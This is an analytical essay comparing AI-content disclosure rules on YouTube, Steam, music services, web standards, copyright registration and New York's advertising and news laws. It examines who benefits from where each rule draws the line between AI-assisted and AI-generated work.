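YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* is closer to a false-appearance test. It requires creators to disclose realistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered, but exempts edits that are mainly aesthetic and would not mislead viewers about what happened. Its exempt examples include beauty filters, AI-written scripts and a clone of the creator's own voice for dubbing. A presenter could therefore read the AI-drafted news article (B) aloud without disclosing the AI's role, but would have to disclose AI footage of a surfer at a real beach.

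Music is an exception to this approach. Creators must disclose AI-generated music if it is the main focus of the video, even if no one would mistake it for a human performance. YouTube's rule also covers content that AI only partly created, so the song (D) probably needs a disclosure even though people wrote the words and melody.

YouTube's earlier rule, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, covered realistic content made or altered with any editing tool, but the current version mentions only AI. A creator can now fake a scene with conventional effects without having to disclose it under the rule, although viewers would be just as mistaken about what happened.

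YouTube no longer relies only on what creators declare. In *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, it announced that from May 2026 it would automatically label videos in which its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use. Creators can reverse most incorrect labels, but not if they used YouTube's own AI tools or if C2PA metadata shows that the video is fully AI-generated.

Because C2PA's examples are inconsistent, an editing program might give "trained algorithmic media" as the source type for a small enhancement, and YouTube might then attach a label that the creator can't remove. The rule on the help page for creators is broader and makes the label permanent on any content "containing C2PA metadata". Taken literally, that would include a video straight from a camera, so YouTube probably intends the narrower wording in the announcement.

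Creators who repeatedly fail to disclose can lose videos or their place in YouTube's revenue-sharing programme. YouTube gives no compliance rate in either document, so it is hard to tell how well the threat works.

### Half of new games on Steam

Steam, the computer-game shop run by Valve, began with something close to an any-use test. Valve's *Content Survey* asks developers about any content, including code, created with the help of AI tools. Valve narrowed the form in January 2026, and PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* reports that it now covers content that players consume. GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* quotes Valve's explanation that "efficiency gains" from AI tools are not the focus. A studio doesn't have to disclose that it used AI to help write code, but it must disclose using AI to make artwork, music, story text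 or translations that end up in the game.

Valve's general documentation still had the older wording in March, so a careful developer might have disclosed more than the form required.

There is no minimum amount, so a game with one AI-generated poster on a wall needs a disclosure, as does a game with only AI artwork. But developers describe the use in their own words, so an honest studio can explain how much of its game is AI-generated.

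Valve's staff compare the answers with the game before its release, but they cannot always tell by looking at something in the game how an artist made it.

Because the notices appear on public shop pages, outsiders can count them. *Three years of AI on Steam*, by fragwyz, collects them for 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) describes a larger analysis, which found that the share of new games with a disclosure rose from 1.7% in January 2024 to 49.9% in October 2026. Artwork is the most common use of AI, according to 松本's *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* (2026).

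These figures show that thousands of developers are willing to disclose AI use, but not how many hide it, because they count only what developers declare. Video Games Chronicle's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use ‘are up 800%’ this year* (2025) reported that about 20% of games released in 2025 disclosed generative AI use, and warned that the true number using it was probably higher. A stricter question is unlikely to explain the later rise, since Valve had made the question narrower.

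Developers have a reason not to disclose AI use. Koselke (2026) reports in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"* that the head of Epic Games, which runs a store that competes with Steam, called the notice a "Scarlet Letter" and argued that it makes success much harder. Epic would benefit if developers left Steam, but the experiments on AI labels make it plausible that the notice reduces a game's appeal somewhat. Some players have also asked for a filter that excludes games with AI content, which would cost developers who disclose AI use more sales.

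### Music services

Streaming services have chosen different rules for music. In September 2025 Spotify announced support for an industry standard that lets labels and distributors credit AI separately for vocals, instruments and post-production. The standard fits the song (D) very well, because the credit can identify the voice as AI-generated without implying that AI wrote the melody. But it depends on the people who supply the song to fill in the credits honestly.

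In June 2025 the French streaming service Deezer began labelling albums that contain fully AI-generated tracks, which it finds with its own detection software. A human composition with an AI voice might not count as fully generated. Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to listeners, went further in January 2026 and banned music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI. A lead vocal is surely a substantial part of most songs, so the song (D) might be credited precisely on Spotify, unlabelled on Deezer and banned from Bandcamp.

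### A graded tag for web pages

For web pages, Weekly proposed an HTML attribute with four values: "none", "ai-assisted", "ai-generated" and "autonomous", the last for content that nobody reviewed. A companion proposal published by the IETF, the internet-standards body, would send similar information in the header that accompanies a page.

When Weekly presented the idea in March 2026, he agreed that the boundary between the two middle values was "probably the fuzziest part of the proposal" and wondered whether it should depend on who wrote the first draft, according to the minutes in W3C's *Web & AI Interest Group* (2026). Another participant asked about rough notes that an AI turns into a memo. The article (B) began this way, and it is unclear whether the reporter's notes count as a draft. Amazon would probably say they don't, since AI created the actual text.

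Even "none" caused trouble. One participant pointed out that it could mean that nobody had disclosed anything, rather than that nobody had used AI.

A longer scale would describe some cases better. The planned *ai_disclosure* module for Drupal, a popular system for running websites, would have nine grades, including separate ones for translation and summaries. But website owners would have to choose correctly among more options.

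The proposal has no way to check the tags, and it is too early to measure compliance. The W3C group first met in May, and in June W3C still listed the levels and the technical mechanism as topics for discussion. At the March presentation, the chair recalled good annotation formats that had failed because websites had no incentive to use them. Weekly suggested that legal duties or better visibility might give them one. He also expected all web content to be at least partly AI-assisted within a few years.

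### Certifying that a person wrote it

If most content eventually involves AI, it may be easier to label the content that doesn't. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" certification for books in January 2025. Authors declare that they wrote the text themselves and receive a licence to use the Guild's logo. Readers can look up certified books in a public database.

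The certification permits minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling and grammar or doing research, as long as a person wrote the text. The corrected essay (A) would therefore qualify if the AI only fixed mistakes, but this is less clear if the AI also made the phrasing more idiomatic. The novel (E) probably would not qualify because AI wrote its first draft, even though the author later replaced most of it. The certification still depends on where editing ends and writing begins, but only authors who want the Guild's logo have to deal with that question.

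That reverses the incentive to cheat, because a dishonest author gains by claiming the Guild's logo, while a dishonest developer under Steam's rule gains by leaving out the notice. The Guild relies mainly on the author's word, but it owns the logo as a trade mark and can act against misuse. The scheme doesn't need a law that reserves the phrase "human-written". An author without the logo has not admitted to using AI, though readers may assume AI was used if the logo becomes common.

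### Why copyright asks a different question

The US Copyright Office already decides which parts of a work made by people and machines come from a person. It does not count prompts alone as a person's contribution, because they convey what the person wants while the system determines how to express it.

Several decisions show which human contributions copyright can protect. In 2023 the US Copyright Office protected the text and arrangement of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not its individual pictures, which the image generator Midjourney made. In 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker selected and arranged many AI-generated fragments. A person's own drawing can also remain protected if it is still recognisable after an AI system has processed it.

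Since March 2023, the US Copyright Office has required applicants to disclose AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim if it is more than "de minimis", or trivial. The Office considers whether the material would qualify for copyright on its own if a person had made it. Corrected spelling would not, so the writer of the essay (A) has nothing to exclude. The author of the novel (E) would have to exclude any substantial passages that remain from the AI's draft, but could claim the rewritten text.

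Jason Allen refused to make such an exclusion for *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he developed with at least 624 Midjourney prompts and then edited. The Office rejected his application in 2023, and he sued in federal court in Colorado. The better-known case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, concerned a picture for which Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the only author. An appeals court ruled in March 2025 that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Because Thaler had claimed no human author, the courts did not have to decide how much human work is enough.

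The Office's rule has an advantage over most declarations because an applicant who knowingly gives false information may be unable to rely on the registration in court. The rule also describes composites well. In the song (D), the words and melody can have a human author even if the AI vocal does not.

But the test measures the wrong thing for an audience, because copyright protects expression, not facts or effort. The editor who checks every claim in the article (B) may add no protectable expression, yet that check could matter more to readers than anything else a person did. Conversely, someone could combine selected AI-generated fragments into a convincing picture of a riot that never happened and could own a copyright in the arrangement, but viewers would still need to know that the riot was invented.

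The photograph (C) is a smaller example of the same difference. The photographer is still its author after removing the passer-by, and the patch of AI-generated pavement is probably too trivial to exclude from a copyright claim, even if the removal misleads viewers.

### Weighing records against declarations

Declarations are easier to introduce than editing records. Amazon needed a form and a definition, whereas a C2PA record needs support from the camera, every editing program and the website that publishes the result. Once that support exists, the record takes the photographer almost no effort, while an author filling in a form has to remember what happened months earlier.

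Support is still uneven. *IPTCDigitalSourceEnumeration*, a page in the Schema.org vocabulary for labelling website data, shows that fewer than 1,000 web domains used that vocabulary's version of the source types in July 2026. This figure excludes records inside files, which may be much more common. California's requirements for camera makers should increase coverage for photographs from 2028.

Text is harder to cover. C2PA can record that AI wrote the third to fifth paragraphs of a PDF, and its format could identify the vocal track of the song (D). But a novelist who copies a chatbot's draft into a word processor usually carries over only the words, not a record of where they came from. Unless one program handles all of the writing, the novelist is the only practical source for how the novel (E) began. A declaration can also cover a chatbot's idea that never passed through the writer's software.

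Detailed records can reveal too much. C2PA allows software to store the prompts behind a work and includes a warning that they may contain personal information. A reporter's prompts, for example, might name a confidential source. Records can also include a small preview of the earlier version. If the passer-by in the photograph (C) had asked to be removed, a preview that still showed them would be a serious problem. A short statement such as "AI removed one person from this picture" would protect that person and give viewers most of the information they need.

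Automatic records work better against carelessness than dishonesty. A photographer who forgets about a small AI edit will still have a record of it in the file's metadata, but one who wants to hide the edit can delete that metadata. A developer who wants to hide AI artwork from Steam can leave it out of the form. A signed record makes it harder to alter the history without leaving a trace, provided somebody checks it.

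Some entries in a record are declarations. If a program adds an AI-generated background that has no manifest, the signer can state where it came from. C2PA also has an optional field for the level of human oversight, with values such as "prompt_guided". Software can detect that somebody typed a prompt, but not whether the editor of the article (B) telephoned the council to check a figure or only scrolled through and clicked "approve".

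## Who gains from where the line is drawn?

Wherever a disclosure rule draws its line, some people must label their work while some of their rivals do not have to, so the same label can inform the audience and help a competitor. Viewers learn something true from a notice that the satisfied customer in an advertisement does not exist, even if an actors' union asked for the notice mainly to get actors hired.

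### What a label does to rivals' costs

A business that has to disclose AI use must first find out where its staff and suppliers used it. In *Real or Rendered?*, an analysis of a New York bill on advertising, the law firm Manatt expects advertisers to audit their material for synthetic elements and set up disclosure procedures. The label may then reduce sales, since people often think less of a work once they know AI contributed.

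Procedures cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one, so they are a heavier burden on the small firm. Lost sales, however, grow with the size of the campaign. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI-generated performer saves an advertiser $3,000 and the label makes the advertisement 2% less profitable. A shop that would have earned $10,000 from the advertisement loses $200, so it keeps the AI performer. A national brand that would have earned $1 million loses $20,000, so it hires an actor. With these figures, hiring an actor makes financial sense only if the advertisement would have earned more than $150,000.

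Each of the five tests puts the burden on a different group:

| Test | Who bears the cost | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | Anyone who uses common software, including the writer of the essay (A) | People who use no AI, and heavy users, whose label looks the same as a light user's |
| Share | Makers of works just above the limit | Publishers who can add human material to get below it |
| Substantial change | People who generate or rewrite with AI | Sellers and users of correction and retouching tools |
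| False appearance | Makers of realistic synthetic pictures and voices | Makers of cartoons and obvious fantasy |
| Human responsibility | Publishers with nobody qualified to review, or too much output to review | Publishers that already employ editors |

### What each group asked for

Unions have generally wanted broad disclosure duties. Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026) collects letters from writers', performers' and journalists' unions supporting a New York bill on AI in news. The supporters evidently had different thresholds in mind. The main memo describes a public disclaimer whenever a company "substantially" used AI. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, described the trigger as AI use in any published news content, which is close to an any-use test. The Freelancers Union described it as content that AI "generated or materially altered".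 The unions were open about wanting to protect jobs as well as readers, and the bill would also have banned media companies from replacing workers with AI.

Press publishers prefer the human-responsibility test. EMMA and ENPA, which represent European magazine and newspaper publishers, want editorial teams to be free to use AI if a human reviews the result and someone holds legal or editorial responsibility for it. In a statement on press freedom, EMMA and ENPA (2025) also complained that AI systems use professional journalism to make cheap automated output that competes with it. An exemption for reviewed text suits these publishers because it exempts their own AI-assisted articles from disclosure but not the machine text that a rival site publishes without review.

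European broadcasters asked for a narrower false-appearance test while the Commission was finishing its guidelines. EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) summarises a joint letter in which public and private broadcasters, and the companies that sell their advertising time, said "deepfake" should cover only content with a real risk of deception. They warned that people would stop noticing labels that appeared everywhere, and pointed to their existing editorial responsibility. VAUNET, the German private broadcasters' association, adds in *Transparency must build trust* (2026) that minor content changes and technical adjustments should fall outside the definition. The final guidelines exclude minor manipulation but still cover deepfakes that an editor has reviewed.

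Retailers and advertisers made similar requests. EuroCommerce (2026), which represents retailers and wholesalers, wanted labels only where there is a genuine risk of deception and an exemption for standard editing that remains usable in practice. EASA (2025), an alliance of advertising self-regulators, opposed any "catch-all" disclosure, arguing that it would cause labelling fatigue. The groups that warn of fatigue are mostly ones whose members would have to apply the labels. Their prediction is still plausible, though nobody has yet tested it over a long period.

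IMPF (2026), the trade body for independent music publishers, which manage songwriters' rights, asked the Commission to separate music that is wholly or mainly AI-generated from music whose makers used AI as a limited aid. It also wanted platforms to preserve marks and detect unlabelled synthetic tracks. One reason is that professional buyers, such as a company licensing a song for an advertisement, may want exclusive rights, which a fully synthetic track may not carry. Another reason is competition, as IMPF openly objects to "the substitution of unprotected synthetic tracks for protected repertoire".

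The song (D) complicates IMPF's position because a publisher can still earn money from the composition, while no singer gets paid for the performance. IMPF supports performers' calls to protect their voices and asks for guidance on this combination. But its members' income depends on the composition, so a rule that counted any song with an AI voice as "mainly AI-generated" could hurt them as well as the technology companies.

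BSA (2026), a software industry association, asked the Commission to exempt some professional and business-to-business uses and to rely on industry standards such as provenance metadata. A month later, in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on Transparency Obligations Under Article 50* (2026), associations whose members range from AI developers to the businesses that use their models said they wanted the Code of Practice to remain voluntary. Common standards would let one company's software read another's marks, but they would also give a head start to companies that already use the standards.

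Google has interests on several sides, because it sells phones with AI cameras, offers editing tools and AI models, and runs a video platform and an advertising network. It objects to dividing photographs into "AI" and "not AI", a position that spares its own camera an unflattering label. The objection may still be right, and California's Senator Becker, who has no phone business, reached much the same view. Any maker of cameras or editing software has a similar reason to keep routine processing unlabelled, since photographers would blame the tool if a small correction led to an AI notice.

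Platforms also benefit when the duty to disclose falls on whoever uploads the content. PPC Land (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google gave advertisers a labelling control in five of its products, but did not give one to website owners who carry its advertisements. PPC Land describes this as shifting liability towards advertisers. The advertiser knows more about how the advertisement was made, but a small business has fewer legal resources than Google.

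Small creators had some chance to take part in the European debate. CEPIC's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the Commission's announcement that more than 180 stakeholders contributed to the Code, including smaller businesses and civil society groups. Still, someone who sells AI-drafted novels from home is unlikely to have a trade association to represent them in Brussels.

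### New York's rule on synthetic performers

Advertisers in New York have had to disclose AI-generated people since 9 June 2026 (Associated Press, *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated ‘synthetic performers’*, 2026). *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset created or modified with generative AI "or a software algorithm". The asset must be intended to give the impression of a human performer who is not recognisable as any real one. An advertiser who knows that an advertisement includes such a performer must say so conspicuously in it. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

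There are four main exemptions:

- audio-only advertisements
- advertisements for films, games and other expressive works, if the work uses the synthetic performer in a consistent way
- uses of AI that only translate a human performer's speech
- newspapers, television stations and other media that merely carry the advertisement

Lobbying shaped both the duty and the exemptions. Damon and Bennett (2025) wrote to Governor Kathy Hochul on behalf of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, supporting the bill entirely on grounds of deception. They argued that synthetic people now look just like real ones, so viewers need to know which they are watching. The letter didn't mention jobs, but LaborPress' *Gov. Hochul Signs Union-Backed A.I. Bills at SAG-AFTRA NY Office* credited this law and a companion law on deceased performers with protections that "mitigate performance replacement". Perhaps the union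 believed both arguments and sent the governor the one more likely to persuade her.

Advertising agencies opposed an earlier, broader bill. In *New York Synthetic Performer Disclosure Bill Draws Industry Opposition Over Broad Scope*, Anderson argued on behalf of the agencies' association that the bill might cover computer animation, digital compositing and autotune, which advertisers had used for years. The bill would also have covered voices, and it seemed to make the whole supply chain liable. Anderson added that a 2025 union contract already dealt with consent and payment for synthetic performers. The contract is a good answer to the worry about jobs, but it doesn't inform viewers.

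The later bill was narrower. A last-minute amendment removed audio-only advertisements from its scope, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Will There Be a New York Law Requiring Disclosure of AI Use* (2025). The New York State Broadcasters Association's *Governor Hochul Signs “Synthetic Performers” AI Legislation Into Law With Broadcast Protections* (2025) describes the association as "very much involved in crafting the legislation" and lists the exemptions for radio and for stations that carry other companies' advertisements among the safeguards the association valued.

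### New York's bill on AI in news

New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) shows that earlier versions of the news bill had sections on human oversight, workplace protections and telling workers about AI. The final text contains only a duty to label news content that someone "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. The Senate passed the bill by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1, according to Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). The governor has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto it.

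The bill no longer includes the job protections, but legislators still assert a "strong interest in the preservation of human news work" in the opening findings of New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), alongside concerns about false and plagiarised content. NewsGuild of New York (2026) welcomed the narrower bill as "an important first step".

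Exempting anything eligible for copyright registration may leave little content that needs a label. In *Fair News Act (S.8451 & A.8962B) Passes*, the New York State Broadcasters Association expects nearly everything broadcasters air to qualify. The news article (B) is less certain to qualify, because a fact-check may add nothing that copyright protects. But Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, quotes the Copyright Office's view that including AI material in a larger work does not prevent copyright in the whole. A newspaper could therefore write a new opening for the article and argue that it needs no label. If the worry is false news, rewarding the new opening, as New York would, seems less sensible than rewarding the fact-check, as the EU does.

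Even so, the broadcasters oppose the bill because it makes them liable for the tools they use, whether or not the story is accurate. They also fear that the attorney general could examine newsrooms to see which stories needed a label. In the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), journalism professor Hilke Schellman objects that nobody can tell what "substantial" means in daily work. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warns in the same article that a court could halt publication of unlabelled material. The copyright exemption only partly answers these serious objections, since an official may have to investigate how a story was written before deciding whether it is exempt.

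Hochul signed the advertising law, but on 20 November 2026 she vetoed a bill that would have made AI services warn users about possible errors. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill. Hochul objected that it treated all generative systems alike, including those used for art, and might conflict with free-speech law. The news bill is narrower but raises its own free-speech problems.

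### Do broad labels protect established creators?

The findings in the news bill are good evidence that disclosure rules can be meant to protect workers, because the legislators themselves stated that aim. IMPF's complaint about substitution is similar. If a label makes synthetic music less appealing, some buyers will return to songs its members publish.

But established creators are divided. AI can replace the labour that journalists and actors sell. The equally established broadcasters and newspapers that employ them can save money with AI, and they opposed New York's news bill. A broad label therefore protects workers more reliably than it protects the companies that sell their work. It can also burden newcomers with little money, such as a solo game developer who cannot afford an illustrator.

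The best reply is that a group that gains from a label may still be right that buyers are deceived without it. Diamond mining companies gained when growers had to call their stones "laboratory-grown", but buyers still needed to know. Suppose 100 people would buy an unlabelled AI song, and ten of them change their minds when they learn from a label that the voice is AI-generated. The seller loses only the ten sales that depended on a mistake. If a human singer wins those buyers, the label has corrected the competition between the singer and the seller.

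That reply works only if the label is accurate. If "AI-generated" on the corrected essay (A) makes an editor think a chatbot invented the argument, a rival essayist gains from the editor's new mistake. A broad duty to disclose with precise wording, such as "AI corrected the grammar", would do less of this harm than a narrow duty with a crude label. So the claim about protectionism is strongest against broad rules that also require the same label for every kind of use.

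### Do exemptions favour software firms and publishers?

Large software companies benefit from the EU's exemption for standard editing because many offices already use products with their correction tools. But the exemption depends on what was done to the text, so a small company's proofreading tool also qualifies. The cost of compliance creates a larger gap between large and small companies. PPC Land explains that the Code requires at least two layers of marking for most content and a free detection tool. A large provider can spread that expense over millions of users. Smaller providers get some relief, because those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for heavy use of an expensive detector, although authorities, journalists and researchers must still get free access.

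Abolishing the exemption would not help small creators much. The essay writer (A) would have a mark on corrected prose, and the large companies could still afford to add it. A clearer definition of correction would do more for a small software firm, which now has to guess where correction ends and style begins, or mark everything.

The editorial exemption gives publishers a more obvious advantage. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* confirms that media companies that sign the Code may rely on their existing procedures, whereas an independent author may have to create their own.

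A publisher's output can matter more than its size, though. If a proper fact-check takes an hour, a blogger who publishes one article a day needs one hour a day. A site that generates 1,000 articles a day needs 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight-hour days. Qualifying for the exemption takes far more work for the automated site because it publishes faster than anyone can read, which the rule is meant to discourage. The blogger's difficulty is proving competence, which regulators could make easier by accepting a dated record of the checks from anyone who knows the subject.

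Publishers reply that their editors carry legal responsibility, which gives them a reason to check articles properly. This is not a complete defence, since someone who publishes unreviewed AI text can also be sued. In return for the exemption, readers get a reviewed article, so a newspaper that skips the review should lose the exemption as quickly as a blogger would.

### Four checks on a rule's purpose

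Four checks help show whether a rule protects audiences or producers. A rule that fails several of them probably gives producers more protection than its stated purpose requires, though the checks can't establish a legislator's motive. New York's advertising law is a useful case because a union, advertisers and broadcasters all tried to shape it.

**Is there independent evidence of confusion?** The evidence should come from someone who doesn't profit from the result, and it should show that people make a mistake that matters to them. Damon and Bennett's letter cites no study. The bill's official justification, quoted by the law firm MSK, includes a warning that synthetic performers "contribute to a false news narrative", which is an odd reason for a law about advertising. Confusion is plausible, since the definition covers only figures that are meant to look human. Whether it matters depends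 on the advertisement. Viewers may wrongly take a synthetic model's hair as evidence of what a shampoo does, but a synthetic clerk waving outside a bank doesn't mislead them about the bank.

The law doesn't distinguish these cases. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) notes that the duty to disclose depends on whether an advertisement contains a synthetic performer, not on whether it is misleading. Researchers could test the difference by showing people both advertisements and asking whether the person is real, then whether the answer affects what they would buy. Until someone runs that test, the law only partly passes this check.

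**Does the rule require a neutral qualifier instead of a ban?** The law does well on this test. Advertisers may use as many synthetic performers as they like, and the broadcasters' association notes that the law prescribes no wording. An advertiser who dislikes "synthetic" could presumably write "AI-generated model". The law is much milder than the EU's ban on "plant-based steak". The Business Council of New York State's *S.1228-C (Gianaris) / A.606-B (Rosenthal)* objected that disclosure under the earlier bill could make consumers feel deceived when an advertiser had used AI properly. Letting advertisers choose accurate words reduces that risk, but it also lets them try vague ones.

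**Do comparable human practices carry the same duty?** A celebrity can publish a ghostwritten memoir without naming the ghostwriter. If a law required the novelist (E) to disclose an AI draft but didn't require the celebrity to disclose the ghostwriter, legislators could not justify the difference simply by saying that the named author didn't write every sentence. They might have another reason, for example that readers care whether any person wrote the book, but they should state it.

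New York's law is fairer than it first looks, because the words "or a software algorithm" also cover realistic people made by animators without generative AI. The broadcasters fear that even a cartoon mascot such as Mr. Clean may need a label, but that seems unlikely because nobody would take him for a human performer. Retouching is a harder case. If an advertiser smooths a real model's wrinkles to sell face cream, the model is still recognisable and the law requires no label, whether a person or an AI tool did the smoothing. That picture could mislead buyers more seriously than a wholly synthetic person holding an umbrella.

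The audio exemption is even harder to defend. Radio listeners cannot see whether a real person is speaking, so an AI voice could deceive at least as easily as an AI face. A short spoken notice would take up more of a radio advertisement than small print takes up on a screen, which might justify a lighter duty but doesn't explain a full exemption. The exemption helps radio stations and advertisers, and leaves voice actors without the protection that screen actors received.

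The statute has no expiry date and requires no study of its effects. Opinions about synthetic performers could change quickly, and a law can outlast its original reason, as America's filled-milk ban did for decades after manufacturers had added the missing vitamins. A review after three years could examine whether viewers still mistake synthetic people for real ones, whether they care, and whether they notice the labels. It should count actors' lost jobs separately, because a label that no longer informs viewers would be a poor way to protect actors.
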